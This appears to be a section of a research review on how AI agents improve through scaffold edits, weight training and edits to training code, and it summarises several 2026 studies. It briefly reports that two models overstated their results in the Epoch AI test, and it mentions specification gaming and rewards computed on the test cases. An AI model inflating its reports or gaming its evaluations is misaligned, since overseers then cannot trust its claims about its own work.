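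*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison from July, measured both kinds of forgetting in the same way: the score on a task at the end of a sequence, minus the score just after learning it. Its main tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, and eight methods from four families:

- *Prompt methods* rewrite the model's instructions or a playbook of advice.
- *Distillation* trains the model on new material while an earlier copy acts as a teacher, which holds the model close to its previous behaviour.
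- *Compression* stores text in a small trained add-on, or adjusts some weights temporarily for each input.
- *Reinforcement learning* rewards correct answers.

The best method depended on what changed in the environment:

| What changes | What worked best | What went wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Distillation | Prompt methods lost earlier gains, and compression learned little |
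| Individual facts in Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning | Prompt methods and distillation damaged unchanged facts |
| Noisy trends in company filings | Distillation and compression | Prompt methods and reinforcement learning did worse on later years |
| An email account that the agent's own actions alter | A playbook and fine-tuning both helped | Success still fell as the chains of tasks grew longer |

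GEPA, a prompt method, showed the clearest forgetting. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. Only SDFT, a distillation method, finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

Learning facts required the opposite behaviour, since the model had to replace some facts and keep others. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, while SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The paper calls a failure to update old knowledge "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning best balanced updating facts with keeping them, but it did badly on the company filings, which required predicting whether a share price would rise. A filing is only weakly linked to the price, so the method often rewarded lucky guesses.

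The email tests do not show whether notes or training worked better. The playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40.0%, but it used examples from a stronger teacher model.

The paper concludes that prompts alone are insufficient for most kinds of change. That conclusion is fair for the prompt methods it tested, but a coding agent's scaffold can do more than carry one block of text from subject to subject. It can keep a separate file for each subject or look up the current Wikipedia article, and the comparison tested neither. The methods might also rank differently with larger models.

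### Training after the scaffold stalls

*SIA-W* (ICML 2026) first evolves the scaffold, then trains the model on feedback from the same task. Compared with scaffold changes alone, the training step added 16 percentage points on LawBench, where the agent matches Chinese criminal cases to charges. It also cut the runtime of a GPU program by 19% and improved the score for cleaning up noisy genetic data by 19%.

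*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the records of each run and rewrites the scaffold around gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When progress stalls, Claude switches to training gpt-oss-120b and chooses a reinforcement learning method to suit the task.

| Task | Start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold changes and training | Earlier record |
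|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Graphics program, microseconds (lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Genetic data, score up to 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Neither account reports a comparison with equal budgets. Training began only after the scaffold search had stalled, and it used extra attempts and computing that the search did not have. The table therefore shows that training helped where this search had stopped, but a longer or better search might also have made further progress. On the graphics program, the search stopped at more than ten times the earlier record's runtime, so a better program clearly existed. The conference abstract's 19% reduction implies a much stronger scaffold-only result, of about 1,260 microseconds if the final runtime was similar.

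Another weakness of the LawBench gain is that the 70.1% is not a held-out score. During training, the model wrote classification programs and earned rewards for how well they did on the test cases.

Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives a model domain knowledge that no scaffold edit can supply. Their result on genetic data is a poor example of this. The data are counts of molecules, and the first trained version of the model added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The scaffold search had never proposed this step, so training may have helped the model find it. But anyone can now copy those two lines into an untrained agent's program and get the same effect.

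### Context and weights on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B and worked through series of related tasks, such as bugs in one code project or faulty queries to one database. It could keep records of earlier attempts in its context window, update an adapter, or do both. Every method had the same task orders, limits per attempt and kind of feedback. The score counted only the first 16 attempts at each task, before the agent had learned anything from that task.

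The average success rates over 109 tasks in four settings were:

| Weights | No stored attempts | Best rule for storing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Updated by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Updated by self-distillation (SDPO) | 27.1% | 49.0% |

Stored attempts gave most of the benefit. Adding reinforcement learning to the best storage rule gained 2.2 points, which is small given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. With the weakest storage rule, it gained 6.3 points and helped in all 20 series of tasks. Training can apparently make up in part for a poor scaffold. Updating weights also took more computing, which makes the strong result with fixed weights more impressive.

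The run records suggest that reinforcement learning helped by restoring checks that agents had begun to skip. Agents with stored attempts no longer had to rediscover how a project or database worked, but they also skipped checks that each new task still needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted answers without running a query, and went back to running queries with reinforcement learning. In one household task, which involved splitting an electricity bill and requesting payments, adding reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that checked the final requests from 6.2% to 43.8%, and successes from 10 of 16 to all 16.

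A rule in the scaffold could also require these checks, but Mirtaheri and colleagues did not compare training with such a rule. They changed the scaffold only by adding stored attempts, not new tools or control flow. The experiment does show that an agent can learn a lot about a particular environment without training, and that training can improve how it uses what it has stored.

### Turning a better scaffold into training data

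The two routes can also alternate. A better scaffold produces better work, and the model can be trained on records of that work. The next scaffold search then starts with the trained model. Lee, Xu and colleagues call their version Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS).

One model, Qwen3.6-27B, solves research tasks, judges the results and rewrites the workflow. The workflow text specifies which sub-agents a main agent should call, in what order, and what each must report back. After this search for better workflows, the agent runs each task's best workflow 18 times, and the model ranks the results. The top 15 runs go into the training set with the workflow text removed from the main agent's instructions, so the model learns to organise the work without it. The first round used 119 runs from eight tasks.

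GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained model with the original on three held-out tasks. The trained model won 53.9% of comparisons after one round of search and training and 69.9% after two, where 50% would mean no difference. It had also learned to do part of what the scaffold previously directed. With no workflow in the instructions, the original model used sub-agents successfully in one of 110 runs, compared with 48 after one round and 87 after two.

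A control experiment suggests that much of the first round's gain came from this change in habits. Across all 11 evaluation tasks, the trained model won 62.4% of comparisons with the original model when neither had special instructions, but only 53.5% when both received a general instruction to organise a team. A short piece of scaffold text therefore gave the original model much of the benefit of training.

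Training may also have made the model better at improving workflows. When the original model carried out workflows written by both versions, the trained version's workflows won 64% of comparisons. Using the same model to carry out both sets was necessary for a fair comparison. However, training had used data from eight of the 12 tasks, and the trained model had tested and judged its own workflows during the search.

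On public benchmarks, MASS raised scores on open-ended research but not on programming. Over two rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 62.6% to 61.1%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 37.5% to 35.2%. These declines are too small to show forgetting. Some of the research gain came from finishing papers more often. On one benchmark, the number of papers delivered rose from 31 to 50 out of 60, while their average score fell slightly.

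Alternating between weight and scaffold updates can also leave the model and scaffold poorly matched. In one *CoEvoBench* (2026) case, training raised an agent's score from 30 to 35 of 51 tasks in the scaffold used at the time. In a later scaffold with better tools, the original model solved 38 tasks and the trained one only 34. More training raised the score in the new scaffold to 42. The counts are small, but they show why each change to the model or scaffold needs to be tested with the current version of the other. *VACE* (2026) does this after each block of training by running the old and proposed scaffolds with the new weights before choosing which to use next.

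### What remains outside the model

Weng, a former OpenAI safety researcher, expects this kind of absorption to continue. She thinks smarter models should keep scaffolds simple and many scaffold improvements may eventually become part of the model, but people will still have to specify goals and context.

Results from training fit the first half of this view. *SkillScaffold* (2026) gives a model written skills during reinforcement learning, mainly for tasks it fails without them, and provides them less often as the model learns to succeed alone. MASS likewise used training to turn teamwork instructions into habitual behavior.

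Goals and context are harder to train into the weights because they often differ between users or change from day to day. A model can learn to check a project's database settings before running tests, but it still has to be given the current settings. Training on them would be slow, and what the model learned would be wrong after the next change. The same is true of a customer's preference for a cheap repair over a complete redesign. Weng's distinction suggests training general habits into the weights and keeping local, changeable information in the scaffold.

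### Agents that edit training code

A coding agent can also edit a program that trains a model. The edit is external and readable, but the learning happens in weights. Whether this counts as improvement with a fixed model depends on whether the next agent runs on the new weights. When the agent (θ, Σ) trains a separate model with weights φ, θ stays fixed and φ is a product, but if the next agent runs on φ, its model has changed.

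The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a later stage of training for another model, Luna, so Sol's own weights did not change.

Agents can already make useful edits to training code. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut about 11% from the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model. In a similar contest run by Prime Intellect, some models did far better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method.

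Much of this work is tuning. In one set of runs in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, two models sped up an image classifier's training by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered starting with smaller images, an idea that led to a record elsewhere in the study, but neither tried it in those runs.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could go beyond tuning (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agent had to invent a training method that improved a model as much as SDPO, a method from a recent human-written paper that the agent's model had not seen. In SDPO, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as feedback on a failed attempt.

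GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars of compute. Both also overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about SDPO, so even a complete success would not have shown that they could invent it.

This tests only one invention, and SDPO does not help everywhere. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, SDPO alone lowered the average success rate. The models tested may also soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

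Edits to training code need an independent evaluator too, and each trial can take more compute than testing a scaffold edit, because the edited code has to train a model before anyone can measure the result. An edit that speeds up a small training run may fail in a large one, so small runs may not identify the best edits.
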